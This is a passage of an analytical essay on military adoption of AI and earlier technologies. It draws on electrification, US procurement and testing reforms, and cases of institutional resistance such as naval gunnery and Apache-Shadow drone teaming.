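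Armed forces also lacked people who understood electricity. Fiske proposed a corps of naval and military electricians in 1890, but the United States had no such corps until the war with Spain in 1898, when Eugene Griffin, a vice president of General Electric, formed one with about a thousand volunteers. Skilled electricians were also hard to keep. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills.

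The Army had to compete for civilian workers and also follow civilian technology. It had wired its coastal forts for direct current while commercial power companies were moving to alternating current. Maintaining a separate system became so expensive that the Army eventually accepted the commercial standard. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a military's progress with a general-purpose technology depends largely on its connection to the civilian economy, where most of the technology is developed.

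### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe test that conclusion by comparing Britain with Russia. Britain had effective military radio in the First World War and could draw on a large electrical industry. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans could read Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt their messages. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans captured 100,000 men.

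The Russian military had tried hard to electrify by training scientists, subsidizing companies and testing new equipment. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, and in 1904 the Russian military was the first to jam enemy radio in combat. Ding and Dafoe argue that these remained isolated successes because Russia had few skilled electrical workers outside the military and imported critical components. When the war cut off imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

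Russia was poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may simply have been worse at adopting new technology. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses and required a narrower set of skills. Russia did much better with them. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines and had launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarines sank eight merchant vessels in 1916–17, compared with 15 sunk by British submarines there over the whole war.

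The comparison is useful but does not isolate the civilian base as cleanly as Ding and Dafoe suggest. The Russian army suffered the disaster at Tannenberg, while the submarines belonged to the navy, which had its own officers and habits. Submarines also depended on electrical technology, and the 2021 draft acknowledges that Russia relied on Germany for their diesel-electric engines. Russia's electrical sector lacked skilled people as well as telephones, transformers and instruments. The case supports the importance of a civilian base, but it cannot show whether the shortage of skills or of equipment held Russia back more.

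### Telling the two theories apart

In adoption-capacity theory, the main organizational constraint is the armed force's own organizational capital. Ding and Dafoe accept that organizational capital matters for individual innovations, but argue that access to a strong civilian base affects all the innovations that come from a general-purpose technology, and so decides which force gains most overall.

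| Armed force | Adoption-capacity theory | Ding and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, with a weak civilian base | Adopts even disruptive uses if it can afford them | Has isolated successes but falls behind across most uses |
| Rigid, with a strong civilian base | Adopts tools that fit existing roles and struggles with the rest | Adopts slowly but is well placed to gain across many uses |

The most informative evidence of why a force lags would be how its adoption varies across uses. If the problem is a weak civilian base, the force should lag even in routine uses that threaten nobody, such as maintenance records. A force with an internal problem should do well in those uses and fall behind where a tool takes authority or status from someone.

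The early US Navy offers a rough test of this kind, because its ships and shore stations relied on the same radio industry. Howeth writes that the shore stations quickly became a coordinated system. Their commanders already took orders from Washington by telegraph, so radio did not reduce their authority. Ship captains stood to lose authority, and their ships used radio badly for years. Conditions at sea were also harder, but the difference fits a constraint within the Navy better than a shortage of civilian skills.

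For AI, researchers could compare the military services of one country, which share a civilian AI base, and then compare similarly flexible forces in countries with different civilian bases. An experiment would be better. A military could lend civilian AI engineers to some units, give others new authority to change their procedures, and see which group starts using the tools sooner.

A strong civilian base is also of little use to a military that cannot draw on it. Ding's *Research* page describes a way to measure the connection between the two through shared research, know-how, infrastructure and investment. Lee (2025) writes in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* that China's policy of combining civilian and military development has sped up modernization, but that bureaucratic delays continue to hold it back.

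### Whether AI levels military power

The political scientist Daniel Drezner takes nearly the opposite view from Ding and Dafoe. He argues that general-purpose technologies spread quickly because private companies develop them and their fixed costs are relatively low, so weaker countries can catch up more easily than in a field like space exploration, where governments dominate and initial costs are high. Horowitz likewise thought commercial AI could narrow the military gap between countries, except perhaps in the systems that need the most computing power.

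Ding and Dafoe reply that a military with one electric dynamo was not yet electrified. They expect AI to reinforce the existing balance of power if the countries with the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian AI sectors.

The disagreement is partly about what to count, because AI models could spread quickly while the ability to use them throughout an armed force spreads slowly. But a weaker country may not need to match its opponent in every use. If a few cheap applications can block an attack, they can change the outcome of a war even while the stronger side benefits more from AI overall. A country can also rely on another country's civilian base, as Ukraine does with Western cloud services, though Russia's experience in 1914 shows the risk of depending on imports.

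Ding has since extended the argument to economic competition in *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024). The fallacy is the belief that the country that pioneers the most important technologies will become the most powerful. Ding argues that wide adoption matters more. Before the First World War, the United States used machine tools in almost every industry, although it did not make the most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. Ding credits land-grant schools and technical institutes, which trained many competent engineers rather than a small elite.

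He finds a similar US advantage in AI. By his count, 159 American universities had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. This roughly measures how many places can train AI engineers, but not how many of those engineers work on military problems. As the pay gap for electricians showed, a country can have plenty of skilled people while its armed forces struggle to employ them.

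### How far AI resembles electricity

Electricity needed power stations, wires and motors before anyone could use it, whereas people can use an AI model over existing networks and on computers they already own. AI tools for military office work and planning need secure servers and networks but can otherwise avoid much of the physical installation that slowed electrification, though drones benefit less from this difference.

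Installation was only part of the earlier delay. The US Navy had fitted radio to all its surface vessels by the summer of 1907, but about six more years passed before a fleet commander relied on it to maneuver battleships. Some of that time went into improving poor equipment, but much of it went into training and persuading people, which is still necessary when a technology is delivered over a network.

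Rebuilding a factory also took money and construction, and some older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s. A headquarters can change its procedures without a new building, so it could adjust faster. Unlike an electric motor, an AI model can also help with the adjustment by writing some of the software that connects it to military data. Officers can give it instructions in plain English, which may reduce the number of engineers a force needs for each new use. That would weaken the case for a broad civilian skill base as the main constraint.

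Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. That is similar to the gap of roughly 40 years between the first important electrical inventions and the rapid electrification of American factories in the 1920s. But they date the completion of military electrification to the Second World War, about 75 years after the first practical dynamo in 1866. The same interval for AI would end in the 2080s.

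A commander can't use either date to predict how long it will take to absorb a particular tool. Navies used radio in war within about five years of its introduction, long before electricity had transformed armed forces as a whole. US forces have already used AI to plan strikes. AI may also transform armed forces as a whole sooner than electricity did. In their draft, Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that more recent general-purpose technologies have taken less time to produce large productivity gains than earlier ones did.

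## The procurement cycle: budgets, requirements, contracts and testing

In Ding and Dafoe's account, a whole armed force takes decades to change. A single tool takes less time to adopt, and in the United States much of the delay comes from the procurement cycle, the sequence of requirement, budget, contract, development and testing through which a state obtains equipment and software. According to Steckler, officials added many of the cycle's rules as safeguards after earlier purchases failed or ran over budget.

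### From requirement to fielding

The cycle begins with a requirement, which sets out what the force must be able to do. It is meant to tie each purchase to a military need and to stop the services from buying systems that duplicate one another or cannot work together. Until 2025, major requirements went through a formal review called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. In the traditional approach, officials settle the whole requirement before design begins. A program can then spend years building to a specification that is outdated because the enemy or the technology has changed.

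The Pentagon starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money. The president normally sends the request to Congress in February, and the fiscal year begins that October. An office that first asked for money for an AI tool in early 2026 would usually compete for a place in the budget for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. To begin sooner, it would need money that Congress had already approved for a similar purpose.

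This step gives elected representatives control over public spending. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, met a House subcommittee hoping for funds to experiment with. The members demanded a line-by-line account, and Shanahan told Steckler it felt like being "punched in the face for 30 minutes". For over a decade, the Air Force has wanted to retire its Global Hawk drone and put the money into a drone better able to survive electronic warfare. Congressional committees have repeatedly refused because the replacement plans did not satisfy them.

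Congress often misses its deadline for approving new funding and extends the previous year's instead, and under these stopgaps the Pentagon generally cannot start new programs. The budget rules also reward committing money early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026) describes officials awarding huge development contracts and committing funds quickly so that the money doesn't go to another program.

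The contract sets the price, the work and the rights to data and software. Competition rules protect taxpayers from favoritism and poor value, but add some time. The next step is to develop a working product. This is the longest step for a new weapon, but the supplier of a commercial AI model has already done most of it.

Software also needs an "authority to operate", a formal decision that its security risks are acceptable on a particular network. Without this check, one badly protected program could let an enemy into all the others. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the process routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. That is well beyond the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. Software approved for the Army's office network needs a separate assessment for devices in the field.

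US law then requires an operational test, which is a realistic field test. Congress created the independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee these tests, because the people who build or manage a system have reasons to judge it favorably. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that one Army air-defense program recently found some of its critical technologies less mature than the contractors had reported. After testing, an official releases the system and the force delivers it to units.

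The ranges below are approximate, and because the steps overlap, the rows do not add up to a total.

| Step | New major weapon | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A year or more | Weeks to months |
| Budget | About two years | None if money is already available; otherwise about two years |
| Contract | Months to more than a year | Weeks to months under an existing agreement |
| Development | Many years | Weeks to months of adaptation |
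| Security authorization | Alongside development | Three to six months or longer |
| Operational test | Months to a year or more | Days to months |
| Fielding | Years for a whole fleet | Days, on machines already in place |

### What the 12-year average measures

GAO's July 2026 assessment covered 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programs, which the department plans to spend over $2.4 trillion to develop and buy. The total excludes classified programs and the cost of running the weapons. Seventy-five of the programs are "major defense acquisition programs", 23 are on a faster route and six have not formally started.

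The average of more than 12 years applies only to the major programs. It runs from the start of the program to "initial operational capability", when some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. GAO had dates for 60 of the 75:

| Major programs | Number | Average time from start to initial capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already delivered | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
| Still to deliver | 17 | 149 months (12.4 years), as forecast |

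Together the 60 programs average about 137 months, or 11.4 years, so the headline figure appears to be the forecast for the unfinished programs. That forecast is probably too optimistic. Six programs have no current delivery date and are missing from the average. Another eight have postponed tests or production decisions required before delivery, but have not officially delayed delivery by more than a year.

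The figure is also easy to misread. Army Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reported the programs' total length as their delay. Actual delays are usually shorter. The newest version of the Navy's main destroyer, for example, should reach initial capability about three years late.

The 12-year average doesn't show how long an armed force needs to absorb an AI model that already exists. Absorption time excludes making the equipment, but much of the 12 years goes into designing and building physical things. A program normally counts as major only if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion on its research and development or $4.5 billion on procurement, so the sample includes many submarines, missiles and satellites.

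The measured period also ends too early to capture usable military power, because the first units to receive a system may be a small part of the force. Much of the work on requirements and budgets happens before the official start, so the average misses some of the delay that matters most for software.

Software is not always faster to buy, however. OCX, a largely software-based ground system for controlling GPS satellites, took as long as a major weapon because the Air Force managed it like one. The Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX before the service's acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the program was not acting on user feedback and that unresolved problems were piling up.

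### The rapid and software pathways

The Pentagon already has a faster way to acquire weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition. It is meant to produce a working prototype, or deliver a system to military units, within five years. The department plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 largest programs now using it.

Many programs on the rapid route started with technology that was not ready. The Pentagon rates technologies from 1 to 9, and GAO generally counts one as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the rapid route with technologies that GAO considered immature. Some of these technologies were at level 3 or 4, which means they were still at the laboratory stage. Pentagon policy says the route is not for programs that mainly develop technology, but it does not require mature technology at the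 start. Of the eight programs now on the route that began with immature technologies, seven still have them.

The F-15EX fighter program started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, so the program may have succeeded as much because updating an existing design is easier as because it started with mature technology.

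Starting from a commercial product has not been enough either. The Air Force is replacing the engines of its B-52 bombers with engines derived from a business-jet model, and expects to take 14 years from the start of the rapid effort to the first usable aircraft. The Army tried to turn Microsoft's HoloLens headset into augmented-reality goggles for infantry. GAO reported in June that, after three acquisition efforts over eight years, the program had yet to deliver an operational capability, and nearly 10,000 headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs were going into storage. Both civilian products worked, but the military still had to fit the engine to an old aircraft and make the headset useful in close combat.

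Software has had its own acquisition pathway since 2020. Under its rules, a program should demonstrate a version fit for operational use within a year of first spending money on development, and deliver new capabilities at least once a year after that. Programs write shorter requirements and sign agreements with users, who help decide what to build next. In March 2025, Hegseth made this the preferred pathway for all software in weapon systems.

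Few of the costliest programs use the software pathway. GAO found three in 2026, up from none the year before, while 48 others used modern software methods on pathways whose requirements rules generally do not suit those methods. Two of the three, a missile-warning ground system and a set of GPS receivers, moved to the software pathway only after their five-year rapid efforts had run out. Their users had already waited much longer than a year, so the one-year rule is a poor measure of these programs' total delay.

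### Fire Scout: a fast contract and a slow aircraft

The MQ-8C Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter that the US Navy bought to fly from its ships and watch for targets. Commanders made an urgent request in 2011, the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. But the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and Steckler uses it as an example of how a program that starts quickly can still be delayed.

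Most of the roughly seven years between contract and clearance went into developing the aircraft and assessing its safety before the operational test began. The operational test took about 11 months, from April 2018 to March 2019, according to DOT&E. Halving it would have saved less than six months.

The Navy did not wait for the testers' findings either, and declared initial operational capability in June 2019, before DOT&E reported to Congress in September. DOT&E found Fire Scout "not operationally effective, not operationally suitable, and not cyber survivable", as quoted in Defense Daily's *DOT&E Reports MQ-8C Fire Scout Not Operationally Effective*. "Suitable" covers qualities such as reliability and ease of maintenance. FlightGlobal reported the Navy's response that it was on track to fix many of the faults before the first deployment, which was planned for late 2021, ten years after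 the urgent request.

A series of accidents then grounded the fleet for months in 2020. In March 2024 the Navy ended testing early on a version meant for fighting other ships, and in its 2025 budget it chose to give up the aircraft altogether. In August 2024 a classified report found this version neither effective nor suitable, according to DOT&E's *MQ-8C Fire Scout*.

The Navy declared Fire Scout operational in 2019, but these results suggest that it may never have provided usable military power. An official milestone can therefore be weak evidence that a military has a capability it can use. The results do not prove that the Navy dropped Fire Scout because it performed poorly, since the Littoral Combat Ships that carried it had serious problems of their own.

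### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration set out to speed up almost every step. In 2025 the Pentagon abolished JCIDS and refocused joint reviews on large common problems rather than individual systems. That November it issued an Acquisition Transformation Strategy, a plan to manage related weapons as a group instead of one program at a time. It replaced program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each with authority over a whole area of capability. The change addresses the kind of problem the Replicator program faced when it had to deal with two offices to buy a single type of drone.

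In July 2026 the Army also gave these executives the authority to release equipment to units, according to *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026). This removes a handover, but it lets the official responsible for fast delivery decide whether a system is ready.

Congress added its own changes in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the acquisition system to deliver capabilities "expeditiously" and prioritize users' needs. It supports the portfolio approach and favors commercial products. It also adds checks on AI. Courtney lists a security policy for AI systems, due within 180 days, and a team to set common standards for assessing models, due by June 2026. Acquisition staff have to meet both these requirements and the Pentagon's faster deadlines, after the department lost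 about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025.

Steckler thinks the reforms have drawbacks. JCIDS was slow, but it helped define what the military needed, and without minimum standards companies may not know what to build. A portfolio executive takes on contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several specialist teams used to share. Central authority also does not guarantee speed. A single office has run the F-35 fighter program for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, and the program has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

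There is little evidence of faster delivery so far. The average delivery time for major programs rose from "almost 12 years" in GAO's 2025 assessment to just over 12 in 2026, but that change doesn't measure the effect of the reforms, because those programs started years before the reforms did. A major program begun under the new rules might not deliver until the late 2030s. Any effect would appear sooner in steps that take less time, such as getting from a request to a contract, or from a new software version to its security authorization.

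The best early evidence on the changes is GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, which compares the services' plans for carrying them out with the practices of leading companies. The plans let users and other interested parties advise portfolio managers, but do not fully provide for developing systems in repeated short cycles or give the managers enough power to trade one program off against another. GAO attributes this partly to hesitancy within the services about handing over that power, and partly to the difficulty of joining requirements, funding and acquisition, which have long been separate processes. A portfolio manager who can change a requirement but cannot move money still has to wait for the budget.

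Past reforms give reason for doubt. An official Army history of attempts to reform defense acquisition between 1960 and 2009, subtitled "An Elusive Goal", found that study after study had reached similar conclusions and produced "only minor improvements". GAO noted that the Pentagon reorganized acquisition again in 2020, into the present set of pathways, to deliver technology faster. The troubled middle-tier programs came out of that earlier effort. *Durable Defense* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that the latest changes will not last without sustained support and structural change.

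Congress has written parts of the current effort into law, which makes them harder to reverse than a memorandum because a later secretary of defense would need new legislation to repeal them. But the law leaves the annual budget cycle in place, and when a commercial AI tool needs new money, the budget can take longer than all the other steps combined.

### Testing as a delay and a safeguard

The sharpest dispute over the reforms is about testing. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E's staff cut by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, arguing that much of its work was redundant. Two former directors of Pentagon testing warned that the cuts could leave the force with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

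Testing is expensive. A RAND study cited by Steckler put it at 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Late delivery also leaves troops fighting with older equipment, which in an existential war can be worse than risking a faulty product. Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks.

The M-16 rifle is the usual warning against too little testing. In the mid-1960s, American troops' new rifles jammed in combat in Vietnam. The Army had switched the gunpowder in the cartridges, and a House subcommittee concluded in 1967 that test data did not justify the change. Body armor is a less clear case. In 2009 the Army withdrew more than 16,000 sets of armor plates after the Pentagon's inspector general found faults in how it had tested them, although the Army maintained that the plates were safe. Both cases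 show why soldiers' equipment needs proper testing, but not how large a central test office should be.

More direct evidence about the cuts appeared in July 2026. GAO found that with fewer testers, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). A commander can often work around a known fault, for instance by keeping a drone away from enemy jammers. An undocumented fault is more dangerous because the unit may discover it only in battle.

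Cutting tests may not save much time, either. The THAAD missile-defense system went under contract in 1992 and failed test after test from 1995. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. Fewer tests would have hidden these faults without fixing them. The Army fielded the first system in 2008. More recently, the Air Force reduced the planned test flights of a hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five, and officials told GAO that the schedule still had "effectively zero margin".

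Delaying the tests carries a different risk. The Air Force decided in April 2026 to start producing its T-7 training jet, although it does not expect to finish most development testing until April 2028. This gains time if the tests go well, but if they reveal a serious flaw, the service will have to modify aircraft already built.

How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would do and how quickly users would notice it. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That is reasonable for a cheap drone, because the pilot sees it crash and picks up another. Software is even easier to withdraw or repair, which is a reason for short tests and frequent updates. But an AI model that suggests targets needs careful testing, even if it is cheap to replace, because it may give no sign that it has chosen the wrong building, and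 every headquarters with the same version could repeat the mistake.

Some of the delay comes from the services repeating each other's work. Courtney gives the example of an AI model that the Air Force has certified for predicting faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would start a separate evaluation and would not be required to read the Air Force's evidence. The services have no joint standard for how much evidence is enough, and they may label their data differently, so testers might have to reformat it before they begin. The Navy would still need its own tests because ship turbines differ from jet engines, but under a common standard it could start from the Air Force's results.

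## Why armed forces resist or misuse new tools

A tool that has passed its tests may still do little good if the people who receive it don't want it or use it badly. One cause is organizational resistance, which comes from members whose roles, beliefs or careers an innovation threatens. They may refuse it outright, as US Navy captains did when they ordered their radio sets shut down. They may delay it by asking for another study or postponing installation. They may also distort it by using it only to support the old way of fighting. Distortion is hard to spot from headquarters because the force still buys the equipment, trains the crews and reports progress.

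Soldiers who reject a tool because it doesn't work are using good judgment, but to outsiders this looks much like refusing to adapt. The warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis may have been attached to familiar methods, or may have been right to avoid untried software in combat. Testing a tool in the conditions where the unit would use it shows whether such an objection is sound. Poorly designed tests can lead officials to underrate a tool or overrate it. The US Navy once used an unrealistic trial to dismiss a gunnery method that worked. A US Army squadron later won an award partly for teaming helicopters with drones, although the training was arranged around the drone's limits.

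### Continuous-aim gunfire

The historian Morison (1950) describes how naval gunners in the 1890s fired from rolling ships. The gunner estimated the range, set the barrel's angle with a small wheel, and waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target. He had to decide to fire slightly before that moment to allow for his reaction time. Some guns had telescopic sights, but these were fixed to the barrel, so the recoil drove them into the gunner's eye.

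In 1898 Percy Scott, captain of the British cruiser HMS *Scylla*, was watching his crews shoot badly in rough seas when he noticed one man doing better than the rest. Without realizing it, the man was turning the wheel back and forth to keep the gun on the target as the ship rolled. Scott changed the gears so that any gunner could do this easily, and remounted the telescope so that the barrel could recoil without moving it. He also rigged up a small moving target for daily practice. The gun, the gears and the telescope had been on ships for years. Scott modified and combined them, and trained people to use the result.

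Naval gunnery became far more accurate between 1899 and 1905. In 1899, five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit it twice in total, both times in the sails. Six years later, one naval gunner scored 15 hits in a minute at the same range, on a target 75 feet by 25 feet.

William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900 and tried it on his own ship. Over two years he sent 13 reports about it to Washington. At first nobody answered, and cockroaches ate parts of some reports in the files. Sims then used more shocking language and sent copies to other officers, which forced the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance to respond.

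The bureau's chief argued that American equipment was as good as British, so any fault must lie in the gunners' training, which was the responsibility of the ships' officers. He also declared continuous aim impossible, although Scott's ships and some American ones were already using it. In the bureau's experiments, five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the bureau had run these experiments on solid ground. At sea, the gun's inertia helps keep it pointing the same way while the ship rolls beneath it, so the gunner needs less force.

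Officials then attacked Sims personally, calling him a "crack-brain egotist" and accusing him of falsifying evidence. Sims, still a lieutenant, wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice. Sims held the post for six years, and the Navy adopted the method.

Morison gives several reasons for the resistance. Some officials honestly disbelieved such dramatic results. The reports came from Sims, an obscure officer 8,000 miles away, and criticized equipment their readers had designed. The Navy had also just beaten Spain with the old gunnery, even though only 121 of its 9,500 shots, or about 1.3 percent, had hit. Sims also wrote so aggressively that officials could not give way without looking weak.

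But Morison's main explanation is that a navy is a society built around its weapons, so a new weapon changes who has status in it. After 1903 the gunnery officer, whom few had taken seriously, became one of the most important people on a ship, and promotions soon reflected this. Morison infers that officials sensed such a change coming, perhaps without recognizing it. He quotes Sims's letters freely but quotes no letter in which an official admits resisting for this reason, so the evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence that the bureau was wrong about the gun.

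### What makes armed forces change

Civilian intervention of the kind Sims obtained is central to the political scientist Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Posen starts from the idea that armed forces, like other large organizations, prefer stable routines. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an organization's effort to pursue its purpose rationally makes "uncertainty of any kind an enemy". Civilian leaders who fear defeat may force a change, often with help from a military maverick who has the technical knowledge they lack. In the late 1930s, for example, British ministers pushed the Royal Air Force to build more fighters for home defense when its leaders preferred bombers.

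Sims and Roosevelt fit Posen's roles of maverick and civilian, but fear of defeat fits their case less well because the United States had just won a war. If Posen's theory holds for AI, armed forces should adopt it faster after a military scare, as Ukraine's leaders dropped their early doubts about small drones when the alternative was losing more ground. Hegseth's AI strategy is a civilian intervention, but a secretary of defense can more easily order software delivered than change how each squadron trains.

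Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, puts more weight on leaders inside the armed forces. According to Griffin's review of the field, *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), Rosen argues that an innovation succeeds when its supporters win an internal argument over how to win the next war and gain wider backing. Senior officers also have to create a path to promotion for people in the new specialty. The US Navy did this for aviation. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers with aviation qualifications, so a young officer could choose flying without giving up hope of a major command.

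Major military innovation is slow because a lieutenant needs decades to become an admiral. USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) contrasts rapid technological change with institutional change at "a generational pace". Rosen therefore thought that major innovation happened mainly in peacetime and that the urgency and stress of war favored smaller adaptations. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) asks whether he was wrong about this. For AI, his theory suggests watching whether officers who specialize in it rise to command, since the number of people with access to a chatbot is a poor guide to who will run the force in 20 years.

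A third political scientist, Elizabeth Kier, emphasizes culture, meaning an armed force's beliefs about the world and about how to do its job properly. In *Imagining War* (2017, first published in 1997), Kier argues that these beliefs shape how officers respond to limits set by civilians. When French politicians cut conscription to one year, for instance, French officers concluded that one-year conscripts could only fight defensively. Officers with other beliefs might have concluded otherwise. On this view, two services could use the same AI model in quite different ways, and an order that works in one might fail in the other.

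In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch disputes Kier's account of France, arguing that France and Britain lost because they failed to carry out their doctrines effectively, not because of the doctrines themselves. Culture, like Horowitz's organizational capital, is a more convincing explanation when a researcher has described it in advance.

All three theories are about why armed forces change, not whether they should. Posen himself wrote that neither innovation nor stability is good in itself, as the US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), points out. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, goes further, arguing that innovation can make a force worse at fighting. He thinks the danger is greatest when a state has taken on more commitments than it can pay for. Its armed forces then gamble on a new capability and cut old ones to fund it before they have good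 evidence that the new one works.

Between the world wars, the British Army misused tanks by forming armored brigades made up almost entirely of them and expecting these to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. These brigades did poorly in North Africa in 1941–42 against German forces that combined tanks with other arms. The US Army made a similar mistake in the 1950s with its "Pentomic" divisions, which it designed for nuclear war. War on the Rocks describes their battle groups as too small for prolonged combat, and the reorganization took nearly a decade.

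If a headquarters dismissed its human planners because a model could do their work, it might have no one left who could plan without the model if an enemy cut its network or the supplier withdrew the model. Fast adoption is therefore a poor measure of success unless the force also keeps what it needs to operate when the new tool fails.

### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

The US Army's attempt to team attack helicopters with drones began well. In 2006 its 25th Combat Aviation Brigade deployed to Iraq and paired the drones of Task Force ODIN (Observe, Detect, Identify, and Neutralize) with Apache helicopters from the 82nd Airborne Division to look for roadside bombs and important enemy targets. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, told Steckler that teaming raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent.

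Steckler's *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (2026) reports that Ball defined success as killing the enemy with no American casualties. By that definition, failures fell from 20 percent of missions to as few as 5 percent. The figures come from the commander, and nobody has published a comparison of similar missions flown with and without drones, so they suggest the idea was promising but are weaker evidence of how much it helped.

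Ball credited the result to flexibility. His unit used both armed and unarmed drones, assigned them according to the mission, and kept changing their hardware and software. When ground towers could not relay radio messages far enough, soldiers quickly fitted drones to do it. Ball passed his lessons on to the Army's leaders, who did not build on them. Griffin's review cites research on the British army in Afghanistan that helps explain how this can happen. The research suggests that good improvisation by units in the field can reduce pressure on the wider institution to learn.

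The Army tried again from 2014, under a plan that retired its Kiowa Warrior scout helicopters and put Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones into the same squadrons. The case for the plan was reasonable. War on the Rocks' *A Bleak Future for Army Aviation?* defended it by noting that the Army had tried at least three times since the early 1980s to buy a new scout helicopter, including the Comanche, which had cost nearly $7 billion. The Shadow was already in service and cost less than the armed Gray Eagle drone. The Shadow could send live video to an Apache's cockpit, and the Apache's crew could take control of the drone.

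The Army's leaders wanted the Shadow drone to serve the Apache helicopter. The Shadow would find and mark targets for an Apache to attack from behind cover. An officer in the first squadron to deploy with both aircraft spoke of giving the Shadow's operators a "gun pilot mentality". Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, called the teaming of crewed and uncrewed aircraft a "critical component" of future fighting. Yet in 2016 he argued against a larger drone fleet: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." This is distortion, since Lundy supported drones only as long as crewed aircraft kept the main role.

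The pairing also had practical faults. The Shadow took a long time to launch, while Apache crews could leave at short notice. The drone could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely, and it needed a proper runway, which engineers sometimes had to build. The squadrons trained to approach unnoticed, but soldiers said the Shadow sounded like a flying lawnmower. Badly placed antennas made the link to the cockpit unreliable, and the pilots were already busy with their own sensors.

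Apache crews and drone operators were also hard to combine. The crews were officers and warrant officers who had attended flight school in Alabama. The drone operators were enlisted soldiers with less training and lower pay, who learned their jobs in Arizona. When a Shadow drone crashed, the unit had to investigate almost as if it had lost a crewed helicopter, which discouraged experiments.

Steckler, who served in one of these squadrons from 2016, says the Army could not admit that the idea was failing. When mid-ranking officers questioned it, their superiors blamed poor leadership or lack of effort. Officers who persisted and reported success did better in their careers. Steckler's squadron was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the Army's highest level of aerial gunnery, but only in training contrived to suit the drone. In 2021 the Army named it the top aviation battalion,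 largely for this work. In 2024, months after announcing that it would retire the Shadow, the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing. It ended the effort in 2025, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

By then, some squadrons had left their Shadows at home when they deployed to the Middle East. One company commander explained that the unit had "more reliable and lethal" surveillance aircraft available there. Apache pilots had their own reasons to prefer piloted aircraft, so their judgment alone would not settle whether the squadrons were resisting the drone. But the Shadow's wind limits, slow launches and need for a runway support the decision to leave it behind. Still, a former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had considered it a "valued asset" for surveillance, while aviation units saw "just a liability".

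The case does not show that culture alone held the Army back, because a more open-minded squadron would still have had a noisy drone that could not keep up. Better hardware might not have been enough either, because drone operators would still have been junior partners and commanders would still have had reasons to hide bad results. Steckler took part in the events and wrote both detailed accounts, so a full Army evaluation might assign blame differently.

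The Army has since disbanded the air cavalry squadrons. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack*, it has also cut half the Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade and is turning towards drone swarms. But another article in War Room warns that the Army could still go wrong by treating drones only as aids to its existing branches, as it did with the Shadow, or by developing them as an entirely separate branch. The article argues that the Army made both mistakes with tanks and aircraft a century ago.

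### Trusting AI too much or too little

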